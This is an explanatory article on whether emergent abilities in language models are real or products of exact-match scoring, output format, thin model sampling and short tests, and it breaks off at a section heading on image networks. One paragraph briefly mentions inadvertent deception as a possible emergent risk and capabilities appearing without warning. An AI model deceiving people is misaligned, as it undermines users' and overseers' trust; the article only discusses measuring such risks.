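# Exact-match scoring, output format and the apparent emergence of abilities in language models

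## Emergent abilities, exact-match scores and output format

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers usually build one design at several sizes, and the larger models do somewhat better than the smaller ones on most tests. On some tests, however, models of several increasing sizes score zero, or no better than guessing, and then one large model does well. Researchers call an ability that appears in this way an emergent ability, and since 2022 they have argued about how much of the suddenness comes from the models and how much from the tests. Many tests give no credit for a partly right answer, and many count an answer only if it is in one prescribed form, which a small model may not yet have learned to produce.

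### Models, prompts and scores

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a decent model might put 0.9 on "Paris" and spread the remaining 0.1 over tens of thousands of other tokens. To write, it repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

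During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in an enormous amount of text. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, so lower is better. This loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow, so a sudden jump on a particular test is puzzling.

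A model that has had only this training is a base model, and it only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with a second question, because exam papers and web forums contain many examples of both. Developers generally then train the base model on instructions paired with good responses. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people know from chatbots.

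To test a base model, researchers have to phrase the task as text to continue. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives a translation example in which the prompt is an unfinished sentence that stops where the Swahili word should come. Most tests in the early literature also put a few solved examples before the real question, which is called few-shot prompting. The examples show the model both which task to do and what an answer should look like, and a model can pick up one without the other.

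*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) defines the two scoring rules that matter most here. Exact match gives 1 if the output string equals the target string and 0 otherwise. If the target is "42", the outputs "43", "forty-two" and "The answer is 42" all earn 0, though the last two could earn 1 if the tester's software tidied them first. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model puts the highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. Under both rules, the test result is the average over all questions. A continuous score, by contrast, such as the cross-entropy loss on the correct answer, changes with the model's probabilities.

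The score that counts as failure differs between the two rules. Random guessing on four-option questions gets 25% right, so a model that scores 25% has shown no ability. On questions with free-form answers, the chance level is close to zero.

Researchers plot these results as a scaling curve, with the score on the vertical axis and scale on the horizontal one. Scale is the size of a model or of its training, measured in parameters, training tokens or computation. The horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the scale by the same factor. Each point is a separately trained model, and large models are expensive to train, so the curve has few points at the largest scales.

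### The 2022 definition and its thresholds

Most of the literature uses the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a scaling curve, the score stays near chance up to some threshold, then climbs well above chance. Schaeffer and colleagues take this to involve two separate properties, sharpness (the change is nearly instantaneous) and unpredictability (no one can say beforehand at what scale it will happen).

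Wei and colleagues collected published results and listed the scale at which each ability first appeared. A few of their entries:

| Ability | Model family | Parameters at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, average of 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, 26 topics | Gopher | 280 billion |
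| MMLU, 30 topics | Chinchilla | 70 billion |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion |

GPT-3 is a family of language models from OpenAI, dating from 2020. Gopher and Chinchilla come from DeepMind, and PaLM comes from Google. MMLU is a large set of exam-style questions with four options each, on subjects from history to law. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored at chance on it at every size, including the largest.

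These numbers come from particular models trained with the methods of 2020 to 2022, and even then they did not carry over from one model family to another. Chinchilla scored above chance on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and roughly the same amount of training computation. Wei and colleagues pointed out that PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA, another Google model, with 137 billion did not. They suggested better training data and differences in design as possible reasons, and warned against treating any threshold as a fixed property of an ability.

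Another weakness of the list is that each of its three MMLU thresholds is just the size of the largest model in the family. The next GPT-3 model down had 13 billion parameters, and for both Gopher and Chinchilla the next one had 7.1 billion. So MMLU performance rose somewhere within a tenfold (Chinchilla), thirteenfold (GPT-3) or almost fortyfold (Gopher) increase in size, with no models in between. Schaeffer and colleagues count this thin sampling of large models among the causes of apparent emergence. For 3-digit addition, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. By those figures, most of the rise came after the listed threshold, between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

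### Why a steady skill can look sudden

Even if the underlying skill grows steadily with scale, the scaling curve can stay flat and then jump. The gap between model sizes is only part of the reason.

The scoring rule can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. If an answer is five tokens long and each token is independently right with the same probability, the whole answer is right 3% of the time at 0.5 per token and 59% of the time at 0.9. Exact match records only this whole-answer accuracy. Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact match on long answers can make small accumulating gains look like emergence. Multiple-choice grade instead applies a threshold. If the correct option's probability rises from 0.29 to 0.31 while its strongest rival stays at 0.30, the score for that question goes from 0 to 1. Zhao (2026) describes the general case in *From Approximation to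 Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. If a hidden quantity grows with the logarithm of scale and only whether it exceeds a cutoff is reported, the reported result jumps though the quantity does not. A test score averages over many questions, so the jump is sharpest when they are about equally hard. If they differ a lot in difficulty, they cross the cutoff at different scales and the average climbs gradually.

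The size of the test also matters. Its resolution, the smallest success rate it can detect, is one divided by the number of questions. One task that Wei and colleagues counted as emergent, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so its score moves in steps of about 3 percentage points. On a free-answer test of the same length, a model with a true success rate of 1% would get every question wrong in 72% of runs, and its score would then be the same as that of a model that cannot do the task at all. A longer test would distinguish the two. On multiple-choice tests, noise around the chance level can hide a small real improvement. With 32 four-option questions, pure guessing typically scores between about 17% and 33%.

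A third reason is format. A test may require a single letter, a bare number or a line that begins with a fixed phrase, and a base model has to learn the required form from a few examples in the prompt. Learning to give an answer in that form is format acquisition, which is different from learning to find the answer. If a small model works out a sum but writes the result in a sentence, or writes the text of option B where the scorer expects the letter, it gets 0. If models began to follow the format reliably at a certain size, all the answers they could already find would start to count at once. Zhao's monograph treats the prompt, the format and the scoring rule as parts of what a benchmark measures, so by its account a score describes a model's ability under one combination of the three.

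All of this assumes that the skill grows steadily, but it may appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues observed that a task needing a certain number of sequential steps might require a network with at least about that many layers (successive stages of computation). Berti and colleagues review several studies from 2024 to 2026 in which jumps remain under continuous scores, and they find the case for a pure measurement artefact weaker than Schaeffer and colleagues presented it. Zhao adds that the explanations can all be true at once. A model might acquire the ingredients of a skill gradually and at some point combine them into a new internal procedure, and a pass/fail score might then exaggerate the change. A sharp curve alone doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

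The difference matters most for abilities that people would rather a model did not have. Wei and colleagues discuss emergent risks such as inadvertent deception and the writing of harmful content, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that emergence worries safety researchers because a larger model might acquire a dangerous capability without warning. Whether a warning is possible depends on the cause of the jump. If the curve is flat only because of the scoring rule or a short test, a continuous score or a longer test could reveal the capability in small models while it is still weak. If the output format is the obstacle, the model may already have a capability that the test misses, and a user could elicit it by asking in a different way. If the capability does arrive all at once, even careful measurement of small models may give little warning.

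### Format times answer

For the format problem there is a simple piece of arithmetic. Where a scorer demands both the right form and the right content, the score splits into two factors:

P(exact match) = P(right format) × P(right answer given right format)

This is the definition of conditional probability, so it holds whatever the model does. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to each question in a benchmark with one-letter answers. A response scores 1 if it is both correct and validly formatted and 0 otherwise, and accuracy is the average of these scores.

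An invented example shows how much the first factor can do alone. Let a family of models give the right answer in 60% of the cases where they get the format right, at every size. Suppose that the smallest model gets the format right 2% of the time. Its score is 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2%. Let the largest get the format right 95% of the time, and the score is 57%. On a scaling curve that is a textbook emergent ability, though by construction the skill at finding answers never changed. But a second invented family, which has the format from the start and acquires the skill late, produces the same curve:

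| Model | Score | Family A: format | Family A: answer given format | Family B: format | Family B: answer given format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.2% | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.013 |
| Medium | 6% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.063 |
| Large | 57% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Researchers cannot distinguish family A from family B by the scores alone. They have to measure one of the factors separately, which is hard for small models. On a test of 100 questions, the small model of family A produces about two well-formed answers, too few to estimate a 60% success rate. The other 98 might also be right at a very different rate. So researchers need another way to check the badly formed answers, such as a more forgiving scorer that searches the whole output for the right number.

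Output format alone can reduce a model's score to zero. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked four instruction-tuned models to solve grade-school word problems and reply in JSON, a notation that other software can read. With a short, plain instruction to use JSON, Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-4o both scored 0%, because they wrapped every reply in code-block marks that the strict parser rejected. A forgiving parser found the right answer in 88.4% of Gemma's replies and 95.7% of GPT-4o's. The researchers work for a company and were testing its own prompt-writing tool, but the zeros do not depend on the tool. A rewritten instruction raised GPT-4o's score to 95.2% under the strict parser with no change to the model, which is evidence that the obstacle was easy to remove. Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) scored 74.3% with the plain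 instruction, so a model's success at following a format evidently does not always rise with its general ability.

The invented example also simplifies by holding the second factor fixed. Something close to that happened in *The Format Tax* (2026), where most of the models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Software that blocks any token that would break the format raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy counted regardless of format barely changed, from 57.3% to 55.7%. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tried the same kind of software on three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and got a worse result. When JSON was only requested, 61.5% of outputs were valid and 12.0% were both valid and right, so the second factor was about 19.5%. When the software forced the format, every output was valid but only 11.0% were right. If the second factor had stayed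 the same, the score would have risen to 19.5% instead of falling by a point.

The share of right answers that Ray counted regardless of format also fell under the forced format, from 19.7% to 11.0%. This suggests that the loss did not come only from bringing in harder questions, on which the models had been failing anyway. Ray's explanation is that a small model often needs to write out its working, and a rigid format leaves no room for it. However, one of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate under the constraint.

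Ray's breakdown by task also shows why the second factor has to be the success rate among well-formed answers, not the overall success rate. On two-step arithmetic, with JSON merely requested, 33.0% of outputs were valid and 32.2% contained the right answer, but only 3.3% were both valid and right. Multiplying the two overall rates gives 10.6%, which is too high. On true-or-false logic puzzles, 33.3% were valid, 36.8% were right and 27.2% were both, so the product of the overall rates, 12.3%, is too low.

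## GPT-3 on arithmetic: exact match against partial credit

Researchers' first examples of emergent abilities came from arithmetic. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on ten arithmetic tasks. Scores jumped between the second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, and the largest, with 175 billion. The largest model was reliable on 2-digit problems, usually right on 3-digit ones and right on a fair number of 4- and 5-digit ones. It also got 29.2% of 2-digit multiplications right.

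Schaeffer and colleagues made arithmetic their main test case because the claims about it were prominent and the public could query the GPT models. They proposed that the models' error rate per token fell steadily with size, and that exact-match scoring made this look like a jump in ability.

### From loss to exact match

The derivation starts from scaling laws, the finding that a network's loss falls as a power of its size. For a model with N parameters, Schaeffer and colleagues write

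loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one, so the loss shrinks as N grows. They use the power law as an illustration and do not need this exact form. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of producing the correct token is

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

which climbs towards 1 as the loss goes to 0.

Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and that the scorer demands all of them. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

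exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L × loss(N))

For partial credit they use token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that one has to add, delete or replace to turn the output into the target. Take 4821 + 3717, which is 8538, and treat each digit as a token. The output 8528 has an edit distance of 1, because one digit needs replacing. The output 853 also has a distance of 1, because one digit is missing, and 1200 has a distance of 4. Exact match gives all three a 0. If the model's only errors are wrong tokens in the right places, the expected number of them is

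token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

The paper's appendix gives this as L(1 − ε), where ε is the error rate per token. Since ε equals 1 − p, the expression should be Lε.

For an answer of five tokens, the formulas give:

| Probability per token (p) | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected token edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.24% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
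| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |

Each row adds 0.2 to p and takes exactly one token off the distance. Exact match gains 3 points, then 14, then 42.

Under the power law, exact-match scoring of longer answers shifts the scaling curve toward larger models but doesn't change its shape on a logarithmic size axis. An invented model family with α = −0.5 and c = 1 billion scores 37% on one-token answers at 1 billion parameters, 73% at 10 billion and 90% at 100 billion. On five-token answers it scores 0.7%, 21% and 61% at those sizes. Multiplying the loss by the answer length L has the same effect as dividing the model size N by L^(1/|α|), which is 25 here, so the five-token curve lies a factor of 25 to the right of the one-token curve. Both need a roughly 480-fold increase in size to get from 10% to 90%.

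Edit distance, converted to the share of tokens that are right, is p, the one-token curve. In this model, then, switching from exact match to edit distance moves the curve to the left, so that the sizes people have tested lie on its slope instead of its flat foot. The steepness of the slope depends on α, that is, on how fast the family's loss on the task falls. Exact match hides the early progress and delays the visible rise, but it doesn't set the speed of the rise.

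### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI's API offered in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two 2-digit numbers and add two 4-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. The researchers collected answers at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, and at temperature 1, where it draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. They then scored the same answers by exact match and by token edit distance.

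Under exact match, both tasks showed the familiar jump when the target had four or five digits. Under edit distance, the same answers improved gradually with model size. The distance also grew roughly in proportion to the length of the target, as L(1 − p) predicts. The experiment's main strength is that both metrics scored identical answers, so only the scoring can account for the difference between the two plots.

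The claim that the improvement under edit distance is predictable has less support. Each curve has only four points, one per model, and the largest model is 26 times the size of the next. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, the model just below the jump in OpenAI's plot, is not included. A smooth curve can fit almost any four rising points, and none of the three predictions Schaeffer and colleagues tested was a forecast of the largest model's score from the smaller models' scores.

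One can also run the formula backwards on published scores, such as the ones for 3-digit addition that Berti and colleagues cite. If every answer had four one-digit tokens, the fourth root of each score would be the accuracy per digit:

| Parameters | Exact match | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 0.32 |
| 13 billion | 8% | 0.53 |
| 175 billion | 80% | 0.95 |

Exact match rises tenfold between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Taking the fourth root of the scores gives a rise from 0.53 to 0.95 per digit, which looks much less like an ability appearing suddenly. But nobody measured these per-digit figures, and taking the fourth root would make growth from any low score look more gradual.

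The same calculation shows that a good deal of the jump came from improved skill. For accuracy to rise from 8% to 80%, the loss on the answer has to fall about elevenfold, from 2.53 to 0.22, while the number of parameters grows only thirteenfold. Scaling laws describe a network's average loss on test data like its training data, which here is mostly ordinary prose, and they do not imply that the loss on the digits of a sum should fall at that rate. Exact match explains why the smaller models looked hopeless, but not why the largest one became so much better at adding.

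### How many questions it takes to see a small success rate

The first row of the table for five-token answers has an exact-match rate of 0.24%. On a test of 100 questions, a model with that rate averages 0.24 correct answers and gets none right 78% of the time. The test can only measure accuracy in steps of 1%, so the model's point on the scaling curve will most likely be at zero.

Edit distance gives far more information from the same 100 answers, because every token counts. The average distance would be about 3.5, with a sampling error of about 0.1. Suppose a somewhat larger model gets each token right with probability 0.4. Its expected distance is 3.0, an improvement that is easy to see. Its expected number of exact matches rises from 0.24 to 1.0, which is too small a difference to detect reliably with 100 questions.

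Schaeffer and colleagues tested this consequence as well. They generated more test data for both arithmetic tasks, kept exact match as the score, and found that all four models did better than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the target got longer, as p^L predicts. So the zeros of the small models had come partly from short tests. (Researchers can also look for rare successes by drawing many answers to each question, a method they use in forecasting.)

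Better-than-chance accuracy is easy to reach on these tasks. The most common sum of two 4-digit numbers is 10,999, and a model that always gave that answer would be right once in 9,000 questions. A model that got the first two digits of a five-digit sum right and guessed the other three would be right once in 1,000, nine times as often. Above-chance accuracy therefore shows that a model's answers use some information from the question, but not that a 350-million-parameter model can carry digits correctly.

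### Where real answers depart from the formula

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that tokens are not independent, and in the appendix they call the assumption of a constant error rate per token "empirically false".

The lack of independence between tokens is less of a problem for exact match than one might expect. If a model samples tokens at temperature 1, the probability that it writes the whole target is the product of its probabilities for each correct token, given that the earlier tokens were correct. This follows from the chain rule of probability, which holds whether or not the tokens are independent. The error comes from using a single p for every token and every question.

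Accuracy varies a lot by position within a number. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) gives the example of 592 × 392, which is 232,064. After two solved examples, Meta's 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models predicted the first digit correctly and with confidence but failed on the last, which requires only 2 × 2. Suppose the five digits of an answer have probabilities of 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 of being correct. Using their average, 0.7, in p^L gives a 17% chance of an exact match, but multiplying the five probabilities gives 12.6%.

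Variation between questions has the opposite effect. If a model always gets half of the questions right and has a per-token accuracy of only 0.4 on the rest, its average per-token accuracy is again 0.7, but its exact-match score is just over 50%, three times what the formula gives. A real test has both kinds of variation, so the formula could overestimate or underestimate the score.

The link between loss and accuracy also weakens at temperature 0, because the model always outputs the most probable token. It never outputs a correct token with a probability of 0.45 if another token has 0.46. The relevant p is then the share of positions where the correct token ranks first. That share usually rises as the loss falls, but it doesn't equal exp(−loss).

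Edit distance also depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues treat each digit as one token in their example of L-digit addition. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) compares Meta's LLaMA 3 and the open model OLMo 2, which have single tokens for numbers such as "147", with Gemma 2, which splits numbers into digits. For a model like LLaMA 3, a five-digit answer may be only two tokens long, so L is 2 instead of 5, and each token is harder to get right because it has up to a thousand alternatives. If the target is 14720, split into "147" and "20", then the outputs 14721 and 14799 are equally wrong because each has one incorrect token. Edit distances are therefore comparable within a model family that splits numbers in one way, but not necessarily across families.

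The most important omission for format is the length of the output. An output matches the target exactly only if the model adds no tokens and leaves none out. Schaeffer and colleagues state both conditions in their appendix but then drop them, because they had no good model of how often a language model writes too much or too little. A base model that has given the right sum may well go on to write another problem, since its prompt was a series of problems. Its answer is then marked wrong unless the scorer cuts the output off after the first number.

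In effect, the model has to get one more token right, the one that ends the answer. Suppose a model gets each of five digits right with probability 0.9 but stops correctly only one time in ten. Its exact-match score is 5.9%. A larger model with the same digit accuracy that always stopped correctly would score 59%, and the entire gain would come from learning the output format.

Edit distance also penalises a failure to stop. If the smaller model writes ten surplus tokens whenever it fails to stop, its average distance is 0.5 + 9, or 9.5, while an empty answer would have a distance of 5. A model that nearly always has the right digits but then runs on would therefore score worse than one that writes nothing. A falling edit distance can reflect better digits, better stopping or both, and the two GPT-3 curves do not separate them. The 2020 results are only weak evidence that format matters.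 In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the largest model's arithmetic scores rose as the prompt went from no examples to one and then to several, as one would expect if the examples taught the form of an answer. But the examples also make the task clearer, and the model already showed considerable ability with none.

### Wanting 38 and nothing else

Jason Wei, the lead author of *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, replied to the criticism in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some tasks that look emergent under exact match improve smoothly under another score, but he argues that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks what 15 + 23 is wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, Wei writes, but partial credit doesn't help test whether a model can add, and any rule for assigning it would be arbitrary. He also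 thinks the choice of score matters because researchers work to raise whatever number a benchmark reports.

Token edit distance is an arbitrary way to give partial credit in arithmetic. If the target is 1000 and each digit is a token, the output 999 has a distance of 4, since every digit is wrong and one is missing. The output 9000 has a distance of only 1, though it is much further from the target in value. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer calls exact match a very harsh judge, and the article explains that it treats a sum that is off by one digit the same as one that is off by a billion. That is true, but edit distance doesn't measure numerical closeness either, only how many tokens are right.

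Exact match is still used for arithmetic, and with good reason, since a model can earn high partial credit while getting most answers wrong. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares leading models of that year by exact match on the first 15 significant digits. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximum reasoning. If every product had 15 digits and each digit were equally hard, the lower score would correspond to about 88% accuracy per digit, so partial credit would give the model about 88% even though six out of seven products were wrong.

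Exact match is still a poor tool for forecasting. It can be the right score for deciding whether to use a model and yet mislead about how close a smaller model has come. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, gives an analogy in *Emergent abilities and grokking*. The height an athlete can jump increases gradually with training, but the probability of clearing a one-metre hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A race organiser cares whether the athlete clears the hurdle, but a coach who wants to predict when that will happen should measure jump height.

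Schaeffer and colleagues draw the same distinction in their discussion. They think continuous scores are probably better for predicting how performance changes with scale, and that anyone who prefers exact match may need a lot of test data. They add that the best score arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no study of whether people's judgements have thresholds.

Wei writes that a smooth substitute score is very significant if it lets researchers predict the exact-match score they care about. His 2022 paper had shown the loss improving at model sizes where the test scores were still at chance, but it had not used the loss to predict when the scores would rise. He proposes measuring the accuracy and loss of several small models, extrapolating the loss to a large one, and converting it into exact match. The formula p^L is one way to do the conversion, and the complications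 about position, question difficulty and stopping all arise at that step. Wei also points out that a smooth score on some tasks does not guarantee one on every task, and gives an example in which the loss itself has a kink.

Barak objects that we may not know what to measure. Success on a reasoning task often requires getting many steps right in sequence, so it behaves like the chance that many coins all come up heads. In addition problems the steps are clearly the digits, but for a complex task that no model has yet solved, nobody may know how to divide it into parts that improve predictably. Even someone who could forecast a larger model's overall loss exactly might not be able to say which new tasks it would solve.

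That objection weakens the more optimistic claims about the result. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The arithmetic experiment supports this only for tasks where someone has found the graded measure in advance. Schaeffer and colleagues also became more cautious between versions of the paper. In their May 2023 preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the NeurIPS version that year, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allowed that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly. Beyond arithmetic, their evidence includes BIG-bench tasks and image networks in which they deliberately produced jumps.

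### Answers with several fields

The exponent in p^L doesn't have to count tokens. In June 2026, Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, proved a version for answers that consist of k separate fields, such as a form with k boxes. If a model fills in each field correctly with probability s, independently of the rest, then a graded score, the share of fields that are right, averages s. Exact match on the whole item averages s^k. The larger k is, the closer s has to be to 1 before exact match shows much, and the less s then has to improve for the score to soar:

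| Fields (k) | Accuracy per field for 50% exact match | Accuracy per field for 90% exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 71% | 95% |
| 5 | 87% | 98% |
| 20 | 96.6% | 99.5% |

Raising exact-match accuracy from 50% to 90% takes a 40-point gain in per-field accuracy when the output has one field, but only about 3 points when it has twenty.

Alpay and Alakkad also work out how much later the rise comes. They assume that the error rate per field, 1 − s, is at most a/λ^α, where λ is the scale, a is a constant and α is now positive. A single field then reaches a cutoff τ by the scale (a/(1 − τ))^(1/α), and an item with k fields reaches it by a scale k^(1/α) times as large. They call this the minimum scale at which exact match can clear the cutoff, but the proof shows only that exact match has cleared it by then. The difference is small. With a = 1, α = 1, a cutoff of 90% and an error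 rate of exactly 1/λ, one field crosses at scale 10 and five fields cross at 48, compared with 50 from the formula.

This delay is nearly the same as the factor L^(1/|α|) that follows from the power law of Schaeffer and colleagues, because an error rate and a loss are almost equal when both are small. As k grows, exact match rises more steeply against the accuracy per field, but the delay means that its curve against the logarithm of scale mostly shifts to the right.

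Alpay and Alakkad then gave nine trained models from five developers 23 problems based on their paper's theorems, with answers that a program could check. They left out the strongest models of the day because those solved everything. Six of the problems asked for two numbers each, the smallest scale at which a given curve crosses a cutoff and the size of the last step up to it. Eight of the nine models got none of the six right by exact match, while the ninth, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, got all six. Alpay and Alakkad present this as the artefact they predicted, in which exact match jumps while the graded score climbs gently.

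The graded scores in Alpay and Alakkad's own figures jump rather than climb gradually. On those six problems, the eight failing models scored at most 1.0 out of 6, and the ninth scored 6. With two fields per problem, an accuracy of about 17% per field predicts roughly 3% exact match, so s^k accounts for the zeros but not for the jump in per-field accuracy from 17% to 100%. Elsewhere in the paper, they name a break in the continuous score as the finding that would count against the artefact explanation.

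The experiment cannot establish such a break, because it had only six problems of this kind and the nine models are not one design at increasing sizes. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, has nearly twice as many as Qwen3 but got none of the six right, so the scores do not follow model size. Alpay and Alakkad describe the test as deliberately small and "not evidence for any theorem", and they base the k-field result on its proof.

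## BIG-bench tasks: which scores produced the jumps

The GPT-3 arithmetic experiment covered only two tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues next tested whether scoring rules (metrics) produce apparent jumps more widely, using BIG-bench, a suite of more than 200 tasks that many researchers contributed. The tasks include guessing a film from emoji, detecting logical fallacies and answering questions in Persian. Many tasks have more than one metric, and the suite has 39 preferred metrics in total.

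Wei and colleagues had already sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand, according to how the scores of GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM models changed with size. Two of them did the sorting together and agreed with confidence on every task they labelled emergent. Their lists contain the following numbers of tasks:

| How scores changed with model size | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 |
| Stayed near chance, then rose well above it in GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
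| Stayed near chance in earlier models, then rose well above it in PaLM | 42 |
| Stayed near chance at every size | 45 |
| Fitted none of these (too noisy, unrelated to size, worse with size and so on) | 40 |

Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists the 67 emergent tasks by the model in which each ability first appeared. For 48 of them, that model is the largest in its family: GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters for 15 tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion for 8, and PaLM with 540 billion for 25. In those cases, as with the MMLU thresholds, the curve cannot show how sharp the rise is. PaLM, for example, has only three sizes, and the largest has almost nine times as many parameters as the next.

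Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are partly subjective, because "near random" has no exact boundary. They list a periodic table task among those whose scores rose smoothly, but Schaeffer and colleagues reprint a plot of the same task as an example of a published emergent ability.

### A formula for jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues first looked for jumps with an existing formula, the emergence score. Put the models in a family in order of size and let y₁, y₂ and so on be their results on a task. Then

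emergence score = sign × (highest y − lowest y) / √median((yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

The sign is positive if the model with the highest result is larger than the model with the lowest, and negative if it is smaller. The top of the fraction is the total change across the family, and the bottom is roughly the typical step from one model to the next. The result is large when one step accounts for most of the change. Three invented families show how it behaves:

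| Family | Results of five models | Total change | Typical step | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Late jump | 1, 2, 3, 4, 40 | 39 | 1 | 39 |
| Steady rise, one gap in sizes | 5, 10, 15, 20, 40 | 35 | 5 | 7 |

The third family improves steadily, gaining 5 points every time model size doubles. But its models have 1, 2, 4, 8 and 128 billion parameters, so the last step covers four doublings and gains 20 points. The formula uses the order of the models but not their sizes, so a gap near the top of a family raises the emergence score. GPT-3 has such a gap, between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

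The formula is also undefined in the most familiar case. If four small models score exactly 0 and the fifth scores 40, the typical step is 0, and the formula divides by that step. Schaeffer and colleagues say that a high emergence score only suggests emergence, and they checked the result against Wei's hand-made labels.

### Most jumps appeared under two metrics

By the formula, at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence. By the hand-made labels, 4 of the 39 did, and more than 92% of the labelled cases came from just two, multiple-choice grade and exact match. (If each of Wei's 67 tasks counts once, 62 of them would make 92.5%.)

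Schaeffer and colleagues argue that if an ability really appeared suddenly in a model family, every reasonable metric for the task should show it. In BIG-bench, however, jumps are associated with particular metrics rather than with particular tasks and model families.

The count by itself is weaker evidence than it seems, because some metrics are used on more tasks than others. The 39 metrics listed in the preprint by Schaeffer and colleagues include "gender_minority_stereotype_score", "log10_p_dev" and "targets_reached", which look specific to one task or a few. A metric that applies to a single task has very few chances to show a jump.

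A metric's share of the emergent tasks should be compared with its share of all tasks. Suppose 180 of the 210 tasks used exact match or multiple-choice grade. Then about 57 of the 67 emergent tasks would use them even if the metric had no effect, and a count of 62 would be unremarkable. If only 70 tasks used them, the expected number would be about 22, and 62 would be striking. Schaeffer and colleagues do not report how many of the 210 tasks used these metrics.

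Even a strong association between metrics and jumps would not show that the metrics caused the jumps, because nobody assigned the metrics at random. Task designers choose exact match when only one string is right, as in unscrambling a word, and such tasks may require skills that models learn late. Berti and colleagues also describe the criteria for labelling a case as emergent as debatable.

Some evidence suggests that long answers are not the main cause of the jumps. Wei and colleagues found that arithmetic and mathematics tasks had a fairly low share of jumps, even though one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. The categories with the highest shares included analogical reasoning, word meanings and truthfulness. These results do not rule out multiple-choice grade as a cause, since it can affect tasks with very short answers.

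### How many jumps could be accidents

With enough tasks, metrics and model families, some curves will jump by luck. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks in BIG-bench, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, and estimate about 10⁶ combinations. But 220 × 40 × 10 is 88,000, and even that is probably too high, because 40 is close to the number of preferred metrics in the whole suite and few tasks can use them all. Three metrics per task would give 6,600 combinations.

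The correction affects how serious the problem is. If one combination in a thousand jumped by accident, 88,000 combinations would produce 88 false jumps, more than Wei's entire BIG-bench list, while 6,600 combinations would produce about 7.

Jumps caused by chance should also rarely occur on the same task in two model families. On the modified arithmetic task, GPT-3's score jumped at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA's at 68 billion, though different companies trained them. Chance is a more plausible explanation for the results on some of the 48 tasks where only the largest model of a family did well, particularly those with few questions.

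### Making jumps in image networks

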